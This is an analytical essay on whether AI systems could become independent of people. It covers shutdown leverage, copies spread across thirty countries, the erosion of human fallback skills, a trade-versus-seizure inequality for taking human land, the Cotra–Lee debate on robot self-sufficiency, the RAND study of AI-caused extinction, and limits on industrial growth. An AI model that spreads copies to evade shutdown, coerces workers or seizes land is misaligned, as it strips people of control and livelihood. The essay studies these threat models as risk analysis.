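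Voters can block data centres. On 3 November 2026, people in 10 US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, and only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same count. State politicians can also restrict data centres. In Texas, a newly elected senator wants to end their sales-tax exemption, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, and the incoming governor had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

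These votes show that ordinary people can coordinate against data centres and will forgo whatever jobs and taxes the buildings might have brought. But the votes give them much less control over a group that is already running, because a construction ban doesn't affect existing buildings and developers can go to another town or country. The voters also had other concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, so voters might accept a developer who ran a clean site and paid the whole town's electricity bills.

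The electricity company could act much faster than the voters by cutting off a data centre's power. Backup generators can typically run a data centre for a day or two. After that it needs more diesel, and the people who deliver it would also have to be willing to help.

### How people could lose their leverage

Spreading out would help the group most at the beginning. A company can decide in one meeting to shut down a model. If copies run in thirty countries, thirty governments have to act, and any country that refuses gains the business that the others turn away.

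People's power to switch off an AI can also weaken over time, without any new invention, as they come to depend on it. When an AI first takes over a supermarket chain's deliveries, the chain can go back to its old planners if the AI fails. Five years later the planners have other jobs, nobody remembers the old routines, and switching off the AI means empty shelves. The group would still need people to load every lorry, but people would also need the group, and it could threaten to stop work.

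Companies and governments could slow this down by keeping trained staff in reserve and practising with the AI off, as hospitals practise for power cuts. But they would be paying people to do work that a machine already does more cheaply, and competition would push them to stop.

The group would also have human supporters. People defended GPT-4o just because it was pleasant. A group that cured diseases, paid good wages and kept lonely people company would have many more defenders, including some who work in power stations. A conflict with people on both sides is more likely than the one Benford imagined, in which an outraged humanity opposes the group. Most rulers have survived because some people sided with them.

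Robots that could do the painters' work would end the dependence altogether.

### Whether the group would go on trading

People without leverage might still keep their place by being useful, and Sandberg made two arguments in 1998 that suggest this. One was that a small group lacks specialists. He guessed that to keep developing indefinitely, a group would have to be at least as large as some size between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

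Minds in data centres avoid part of this problem, since one trained specialist can be copied ten thousand times overnight. But copies of a chemist start with only that chemist's knowledge, and the group would still be short of skills that people learn with their hands, such as feeling that a valve is about to stick.

Sandberg's other argument was comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose the group's machines can produce either 1,000 engineering designs or 10 metres of pipeline in an hour, while a person can produce one design or one metre. The machines are faster at both, but the group gives up 100 designs for each metre it lays, while the person gives up only one. If the group trades 50 designs for each metre, it gives up half as many designs as it would by laying the pipe itself, and the person gets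 50 designs for an hour's work instead of one. Sandberg added that an advanced group has reason to share its knowledge, because better-informed partners make better customers.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the group's machine time is scarce. If the group can build and run another pipe-laying machine for less than it pays people, it will do so, and wages will fall until people cost no more than the machine. Comparative advantage implies that people can still earn some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, even though they could pull a plough as well as ever.

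The argument also assumes that each side keeps its own land and energy, as two countries do in the textbook version. A much stronger side could consider taking them. Let G be what the group gains each year from trading with people, R what it could gain by using their land and energy itself, and C the yearly cost of taking and holding them. For a group that cares only about its own gain, trade is the better choice if

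G > R − C

and comparative advantage proves only that G is greater than zero.

R could be very large. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would supply 20 kilowatts, at roughly 10 watts per square metre averaged over day and night. The land that feeds one person could power one of Henson's fast minds instead, and hardly any human worker could earn enough to outbid it.

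A group that obeyed the law would have to buy or rent the land. Landowners would then grow rich, while people who live on wages would be unable to afford food and housing. Other groups might let people keep their land because they cared about them or had promised to. The inequality does not apply to those groups.

Something similar has happened between humans. In the eighteenth century, British merchants bought deerskins from the Cherokee, and both sides wanted the trade. By the 1830s settlers wanted Cherokee land, much of it for cotton, and the United States army drove the Cherokee west. The Cherokee were still willing to trade, but the settlers wanted the land more than any goods the Cherokee could sell them.

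For a group confined to data centres, the inequality strongly favours trade at first. G is enormous because the power would go off without people. R is close to zero because the group needs people to cover a field with solar panels, and C is high because it would also need people to seize the land. As machines take over manual work, G falls and R rises. C also falls once the group can take land without relying on soldiers who might refuse.

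## An AI population that could survive without people

Vinge never defined the infrastructure that he expected a post-singularity group to have soon. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the evaluation group METR, supplied a definition in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She described a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting chips, power plants, factories and robots that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought that one might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

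No law of physics forbids an AI population that could survive without people. Life has maintained and copied itself on Earth for more than three billion years, using sunlight and common elements. The obstacles are practical, and the dispute is about how long machines would take to overcome them.

### What would have to keep running

If everyone died tonight, electricity would be the first problem. Most coal and gas plants would run out of fuel or shut down because of a fault within days, and the data centres would lose power. Solar panels and dams would last longer, until a cable failed or a storm brought down a line. A self-sufficient population would need robots to repair the lines, the power plants and the buildings around its computers. Cotra compares this upkeep to the way a living body constantly fights decay.

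The chips would outlast the power supply. If one in ten working chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years and a tenth after 22 years. The population could make the chips last longer by keeping most of them switched off as spares. It would have years, perhaps decades, to start making chips if the electricity stayed on.

To make more copies of itself, the population could first improve its software so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that it would need more hardware. It would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and build places to house the chips and power stations to run them. Cotra adds that over longer periods it would have to replace raw materials that ran out, cope with its own heat and pollution, and prepare for geomagnetic storms,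 which can damage power grids.

Some of these steps depend on very few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. The use of AI models scores about 1,150, advanced chip packaging 8,100, and gallium production close to 9,800. The most advanced lithography scores 10,000 because one company makes all the machines.

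If an input like that disappeared, it couldn't be replaced quickly at any price, and production of everything made with it would stop. But Akimitsu found that the concentration is mostly due to where people have built processing plants, and much less to geology. Gallium is a trace element in aluminium ore, and silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. An AI population would therefore have little need to seize rare deposits. It would have to run or rebuild a few extremely complicated plants, whose equipment also has long supply chains. One of the most advanced lithography machines contains about 100,000 parts.

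Cotra's definition depends on what AI systems actually run, as well as on what they could run. An AI might know how to maintain a power station, but if people still did the repairs and there were no robots on site, it would struggle to keep the power on after a plague. She expects AI systems to take over work soon after they become able to do it, because AI companies and chip makers will race to automate whatever they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. This is plausible for a chip designer but less so for a copper mine or an electricity company, with its regulators and forty-year-old equipment, although Cotra replies that AI companies could move into slow industries themselves.

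In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely produce something on their own. Farming has not reached it. Tractors have multiplied harvests, but output would fall to zero without human labor. A self-sufficient AI population needs only adequacy, but at every essential step. Its robots could be slow, clumsy and far more expensive than human workers, as long as they made replacements faster than they broke.

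### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra kept to her forecast that an AI population would more likely than not be able to survive without people within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

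Lee argues mainly from experience. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but Lee expects the company to take years more to build the factories and get the permits needed to make most taxis driverless.

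These examples have the same weakness as More's steel mills and telephones, because delivery robots and taxis have to persuade customers and city governments to accept them. But Lee also recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long fixing the remaining errors would take. That delay came from the software having to learn to handle rare events, not from customers, and mines and chip plants also have many rare events.

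The two sides have had trouble persuading each other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people who expect slow change have heard similar excitement about television and computers, so they discount any new prediction of fast change. She said that people who expect fast change have heard many vague appeals to bottlenecks, and found that each one they looked into would slow things down without stopping them. Cotra says she leans towards the second group.

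An earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), gave a longer estimate than either of theirs. It listed 21 technologies that machines would need to sustain themselves, such as self-repair and the ability to gather resources, and concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century. That estimate deserves little weight because the difficulty ratings came from chatbots. Yamakawa's more useful finding was that human help could shorten the wait considerably.

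Cotra's forecast relies on such help. She told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outdo the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or a few years those robots might do everything needed to make more AI. People might do this work for ordinary wages, and they would lose their leverage once the robots could replace them.

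### Brains or bodies

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra mainly blames the robots' lack of intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) provides some evidence for her view. It reports that a surgical robot under human control can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside, so existing machinery can do delicate work when it is controlled intelligently enough. However, the paper also lists cost as the other main barrier. A surgical robot costs around two million dollars and is used only in an operating theatre.

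How suddenly things could change depends on whether robots are held back by their software or their hardware. If they lack only good enough software, one update could make every suitable robot in the world useful overnight, but if they lack good enough hardware, somebody has to design, build and ship new robots.

Lee thinks the bodies are still far behind, especially the hands. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks harder but is easier for a robot, because it mostly requires calculating how a body moves. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn a human sense of touch. She also gave the usual reply, that other sensors may make up for this, as laser and radar do for self-driving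 cars.

Hands are probably the easiest of Lee's obstacles to overcome. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs, though people might first have to fit existing machines with bigger knobs. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that the company Physical Intelligence has already done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

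The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very low base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 for the same period, and Gasgoo (2026) reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). Even by the lowest count, output has more than doubled in a year.

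Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI population would need. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 19% guided or served customers, 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. The last two groups come to about 4,000 robots worldwide, some of them on trial. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots rented for entertainment.

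### Robots that wear out

Robots' durability is a more serious problem than their hands. Lee describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee also imagines a robot that has to return to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. Nobody would buy it, so it would never spread widely enough to replace people.

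The effect on numbers is easy to work out. If factories make P robots a year and each works for L years, the number in service settles at

N = P × L

Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. At 3 million a year, the workforce would be 30 million if robots lasted ten years, but only about 58,000 if they lasted a week. Output would have to double nine times to make up the difference.

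If robots can repair each other, L in this calculation should be the life of the parts that are hard to replace. A worn elbow motor matters much less if another robot can replace it in ten minutes. At present, though, robots are worst at fiddly, unpredictable work such as repair.

Factory construction and the supply of reducers limit how fast output can rise. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Reducers are precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement robots need. If robot makers took the world's entire supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect that supply to grow because making reducers requires less precision than making chips. Their estimates leave out robots that build robots and assume human managers, so a superhuman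 manager might do better.

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if robots had bodies as good as humans' and output doubled every year. He agreed that growth in manufacturing becomes predictable once it is under way, but said that repair was a separate problem. Lee spoke of 100 million or a billion robots following a good prototype. If output doubled yearly from the 50,000 robots that Counterpoint Research expects in 2026, the total ever built would reach 100 million in 2036, when Cotra's ten years are up, and a billion by 2040. Yearly installations of solar panels, an industry known for fast growth, have doubled a little faster than every three years since 2010. At that pace, the total number of robots built would reach 100 million around 2050.

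Cotra's date therefore requires either that the number of durable robots grow unusually fast for a decade or that an AI population need far fewer than 100 million of them. Lee's median of fifty years looks too long if a good, durable robot arrives in the next ten, because he estimates that going from such a prototype to mass use would take only 10 to 20 years.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

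Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no manual contains, such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Chip plants are already among the most automated factories. In a modern one, wafers travel between machines in sealed boxes on overhead rails, and software decides where each box goes. Lee suspects that most of the routine work has been automated and that the people who remain are there largely because machines break. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, still employs more than 80,000 people. Software and robots can therefore perform a very high share of the tasks in a plant that would still stop without its staff.

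Cotra replied that automating the skills of a Taiwanese technician is profitable, so companies will train AI on them before any disaster. She added that future AI may be so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubted that automation would be profitable, since replacing the staff would not necessarily make a plant run much faster. Cotra and Collier answered that the profit would come from building more plants, for which there are too few trained people. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable but wondered whether the shortage was of labor or of expertise.

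TSMC's first plant in Arizona offers some evidence for both sides. The company postponed production from 2024 to 2025, blamed a shortage of skilled workers and brought in technicians from Taiwan. Once the plant was running, it soon matched the quality of similar plants in Taiwan. It seems that unwritten knowledge can be transferred overseas in a few years if the people who have it go too. In Lee's story the technicians are dead, so the outcome would depend on how much the AI had learned while they were alive.

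An AI that had watched them for five years might need only months to restart production, while one that had only textbooks might need decades, during which its existing chips would be failing.

Chips are also the part of the supply chain with the most money in it. Collier pointed out that thousands of less lucrative components and materials go into them, and hardly anyone has a reason to train an AI specially for each. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these jobs together, much as language models learned to write code, essays and history answers at about the same time from one broad body of training. But those models learned from text people had already put online for other reasons. Nobody has a comparable record of how it feels to loosen a rusted valve, so somebody would have to collect one.

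### How many people it would still need

An AI population could come close to self-sufficiency while still needing some people. Cotra asked Lee about a version that relied on a thousand unskilled workers wearing earpieces and head cameras so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee put the number of workers at tens of millions. He thought AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

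Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain AI today. In her scenario, millions of robots would do almost all the physical work and thousands of people would do the rest. Lee objects that the remaining work is spread all over the world. Somebody has to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, the person who does the other 1% still has to be in Chile.

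As a rough calculation, suppose AI now depends on 30 million people and robots take over 99.9% of their work. If the remaining work were all in one place, 30,000 people could do it. But if it is spread over 100,000 mines, ports, substations and factories, and each needs someone on hand day and night, it would take 500,000, because covering one post around the clock takes about five people. Automating more of the work at a site does not reduce those five until no task there needs a person.

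The number of sites matters more than the amount of work, and an AI population could reduce the number of sites. It wouldn't need most clothing factories or airports. It could also use older chips that need fewer exotic materials, and one travelling crew could look after many sites where a day's delay did no harm. Lee's estimate of tens of millions would keep something like the present economy going, which is more than the AI would need. Cotra's estimate of thousands would be enough only if somebody had redesigned the supply chain around a shortage of people, and companies that can hire more workers have little reason to do that.

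Cotra cares about the number because it changes how an AI might take over. Tens of millions of people would be hard to control, but an AI could coerce a few thousand or find that many willing helpers.

Lee argued that if an AI needed only a thousand robot bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. That would take 52,000 robots a year, about as many as the world will make in 2026.

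### A shortcut through microscopic machines

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are only one possible route. AI systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that AI might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that replicate within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such a population would not need quartz mines or lithography machines.

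Bacteria show that part of this is possible. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and if one divided every hour and had enough food, its descendants would weigh a kilogram after about two days. But no bacterium can run a large AI model or repair a power line. Somebody would have to design one that could do these things or build something else that could, and test each design in a laboratory. Bostrom's point about missing tools applies here too.

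Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but he thinks this might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra finds it hard to assign the shortcut a very low probability. Their disagreement is about how many experiments a superhuman mind would need, which is unknown. Forecasts about humanoid robots can start from production figures, but none exist for this route. The possibility of a shortcut is therefore a reason to be less confident in Lee's dates, but a poor reason to adopt any particular earlier date.

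### If people died too soon

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its electricity. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction and described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The study found that an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support.

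An AI's ability to keep running without people matters because killing the last survivors would take time. Vermeer calculates that even a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places that the AI would have to reach. RAND's 2025 report also considers drones that spread a disease. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that, after enough deaths, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

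The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control without killing everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI in control could keep people working until it no longer needed them. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI could rule while still depending on people for important physical tasks. But Germany had an army in the Netherlands to keep control, and an AI without robots would need human soldiers to do that.

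An AI's dependence on people protects them from extinction much better than from being ruled. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which people restore AI systems after failures. While the AI cannot restore itself, a shrinking human population weakens it too, which stops it from driving people extinct. Once the AI can restore itself, this protection can disappear. But the model describes gradual change over many generations. An AI that released a plague without realising how much it depended on people would destroy both before this feedback could save them.

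### What would show who is right

Cotra wants someone to map everything that goes into making and running AI, and to count how many people could die without affecting it. If her dates are right, the number of people AI needs should fall noticeably over the next few years, whichever kind of machine replaces them. She would also watch for better robotic hands and for robots that keep working when someone moves the objects around them. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years, she would forecast a later date for the robot route.

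Lee would watch how much humanoid robots cost, how many there are and how easily people can repair them. He expects companies to prefer cheaper, specialised machines, with a person on hand to bring parts and fix breakdowns. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to Lee that people remained essential, while Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency. So far, buyers have behaved as Lee expects. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, about 35 for every humanoid.

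Shipments alone would not settle the matter. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) points out that making a humanoid robot today does not require other humanoids. Robots could take over most robot-making while there were still few of them, or outnumber people while humans still ran the factories. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 shipments a year by 2030. If shipments were at that level in 2030 and most of the robots were still performing or collecting data, Cotra's ten years would look very unlikely. If shipments were several million a year, and most of the robots were doing paid work and running for months between repairs, Lee's fifty years would look much too long.

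A more direct test could be to keep people out of a chip plant for a month, let machines handle every breakdown, and see whether the plant still produced good chips. Success would answer Lee's doubts about the part of the supply chain he considers hardest to learn, though mines and power stations would still need to be tested.

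## A self-copying industry on Earth

If machines could do every physical job without people, including running chip plants, mines and power stations and making more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit industry. Industry could then grow as fast as factories could produce more factories, until the Earth could not supply, power or cool any more of them.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides this growth into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally microscopic machines replace the robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and say they are not very confident in its methods.

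### From human hands to microscopic machines

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold in the first stage, when AI coaches workers who wear cameras and microphones. They get a factor of two from making ordinary workers as good as the best, a factor of three from running ordinary firms as well as the top ones, and another factor of two from office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work.

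Multiplying these factors probably counts some gains twice, because top firms do well partly by hiring the best workers. Extra workers also add little where machines limit production. An aluminium smelter already runs day and night, and doubling its staff would not double its output. Heavy industry, which supplies the metal for robots, would probably gain much less than tenfold.

The robot stage begins when robots can do everything needed to make more robots. American factories produce about a dollar of value a year for every two dollars of buildings and equipment. If they made nothing but more factories, they would double in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar think that AI management could cut this to a year or less. They also consider a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on robot makers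 using factories that already exist. Building new ones at that pace would cost far more, so this estimate of the doubling time also comes out at about a year.

Both estimates are loose. Davidson and Hadshar write in one place that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and in another that doubling would take a few years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

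Growth could speed up, because products usually get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the records of other industries, that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The figure for the economy as a whole is about three. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take half a year each, the next three a quarter of a year, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into six years. Von Foerster used this kind of formula to project an infinite population in 2026. The formula stops working when designs stop improving or a necessary input runs short.

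Microscopic machines come last, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast by looking at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the industry might eventually double in days or weeks. But rats can only multiply that fast if they are supplied with grain, and the fields that grow the grain don't double every six weeks. A self-copying industry would also have to copy whatever supplies its energy and materials.

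### What the input-output tables add

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar doubling time from much better data. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. An aluminium smelter, for instance, buys ore, electricity and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

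The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth such an economy could sustain. Imagine an economy with one product, which serves as both raw material and machinery. Making a tonne of it a year uses up 0.5 tonnes as material and requires 0.6 tonnes of machinery, of which 0.05 tonnes wears out each year. That leaves 0.45 tonnes for new machinery. The economy can therefore grow at a rate of 0.45/0.6, or 75% a year, and double in about 11 months. With hundreds of products, the same calculation becomes

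x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists how much each industry makes. For each unit of output, A gives the materials used up, D the machinery that wears out, and B the machinery required. Von Neumann's method finds the largest growth rate, g, that satisfies the equation, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive would barely change the growth rate. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

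The calculation assumes that machines can do all the work, which Cotra and Lee dispute, and that they use 2017 methods. New technology would make growth faster. It also assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If people consumed half, output would double every 20 months. Binder expects competition to keep consumption down, since a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons.

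Growth would also start more slowly than this, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

The main weakness of the tables is that they record goods by their monetary value. A billion dollars of chip-making equipment looks the same whether or not it includes the lithography machines that only one company can make, so the tables can miss a shortage of one irreplaceable item. Binder argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone could move to the remaining task. This assumes that anyone can learn the task, which isn't true of work that depends on the unwritten knowledge of a few thousand technicians in Taiwan.

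A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, because we can't tell from 2017 purchasing records whether machines will learn to do all the work, or whether governments will let them.

### The energy payback bound

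Energy sets a limit that better management cannot remove. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day. It repays its energy in ten days. If all the power from N panels goes into making more panels, and the payback time is τ, then

dN/dt = N/τ

and N doubles every 0.69τ. Here the number of panels can grow by at most 10% a day, which means doubling in about a week. This would be true even if labour, factories and raw materials were free. An industry that needed some of the power for anything else would grow more slowly.

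The formula gives a hard limit because it follows from the conservation of energy, but the payback time depends on the design of the panel. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so their number could double in eight months at best. Binder estimates that an economy running entirely on electricity would take closer to two years than one to double. Oil would allow faster growth at first, but the cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them would do terrible damage to the climate.

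Much of the material in a solar panel protects it from 25 years of weather. An industry that doubles every few months has little use for a panel that lasts so long. Binder therefore sketched a disposable one, a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and works for a year. In about ten days, it would generate the energy needed to make it, along with its batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. After accounting for factories and supply-chain delays, he finds that the power supply could double every ten days to a month.

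Nobody has built this system, and one of its battery catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. But the result is close to Davidson and Hadshar's "days or weeks", and it depends on the energy needed to make plastic and metal, which engineers understand far better than how to build a mechanical rat. Microscopic machines would face the same bound, because they would also have to collect enough energy to make their copies. Those working at night or far from their collectors would need batteries and cables too.

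### Waiting for a grid connection

Power supplies now grow far more slowly than any of this. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts world electricity consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 and forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026. At that rate, consumption doubles in about 20 years.

Data centres are growing faster. Their electricity use rose by almost 20% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The IEA expects it to grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). It expects power use by AI-focused data centres to triple over the same period (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*), which means doubling about every three years. Even the part of the economy attracting the most investment is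 therefore growing at about a third of Binder's pace.

The IEA blames shortages of gas turbines, transformers, memory chips and chip packaging, along with delays in connecting to the grid and building power lines. These delays can last years. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to the grid, including power stations, batteries and large customers. The world's data centres together draw about 55 gigawatts on average.

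The agency thinks that up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects could connect in the near term if grid companies used their lines better and regulators changed the rules. So perhaps two thirds of the queue is waiting for something other than new power lines. A group with its own land and generators could skip the queue. Some American developers already burn gas on site for this reason, but they must wait for turbines. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

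Permits would slow a self-copying industry only while people could enforce them. The industry would still have to build the turbines and transformers, and Binder's figure of four years for the first doubling of electricity is a fair guess at how long that would take.

### Metals and land

Binder argues that metals would not stop the growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest. This is convincing for iron, which is abundant, but less so for copper. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and most of it is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings, cables and machines without changing their design would take as much again. Three doublings would take another 5,600 million tonnes, roughly all the copper that geologists think exists in usable deposits, including undiscovered ones.

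The industry would have to replace copper, most likely with aluminium. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one at half the weight. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) gives evidence that such changes are normal. Between 1960 and 2019, the use of aluminium grew by 4.6% a year, while that of tin and lead grew by about 1%. Those changes took place over six decades, though, and an industry that doubles every year would have about three years to replace copper. Machines could redesign a motor in an afternoon, but they would still have to rebuild the factories that make motors.

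Growth doesn't destroy metals, so the industry could recycle old machines into new ones. With enough energy, it could also extract metal from rock that contains less of it. The main requirement for getting more metal would therefore be energy. Smelting a tonne of aluminium, for example, takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, as much as a typical American home uses in a year and a half.

Solar power takes up land. Present solar farms produce about 10 watts per square metre. If they covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 1,500 terawatts, which is six doublings from today's 20. Panels laid edge to edge in sunny places could average 40 watts per square metre. At that density, the land would supply 6,000 terawatts, or eight doublings.

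An industry that doubled every year and covered an eighth of the land would need all of it three years later. People would object well before then, because they live and grow food on that land. A group that had found it better to trade with people than to take their land would then have a strong reason to reconsider that choice.

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each. That would be one robot for every 1.5 square metres of land, leaving no room for factories or solar panels.

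### How much heat the Earth can lose

Nuclear power needs much less land than solar power, and fusion would too. But all that energy still ends up as waste heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured in kelvins from absolute zero. Let F be the sunlight the Earth absorbs per square metre, Q the waste heat that machines add, and T₀ the temperature without them. Then

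T = T₀ (1 + Q/F)^¼

F averages about 238 watts per square metre over the Earth's whole surface, day and night, and T₀ is 288 kelvins, or 15 °C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies this formula to planets with growing industries. It puts humanity's present waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. In total, people release 23 terawatts of heat and the Earth receives about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, according to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*.

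It does not take many doublings to close that gap.

| Waste heat per square metre | Total power | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Warming by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 watt | 510 terawatts | 4.7 | 0.3 °C |
| 20 watts | 10,200 terawatts | 9.0 | 6 °C |
| 50 watts | 25,500 terawatts | 10.3 | 14 °C |
| 238 watts (equal to absorbed sunlight) | 121,000 terawatts | 12.6 | 54 °C |

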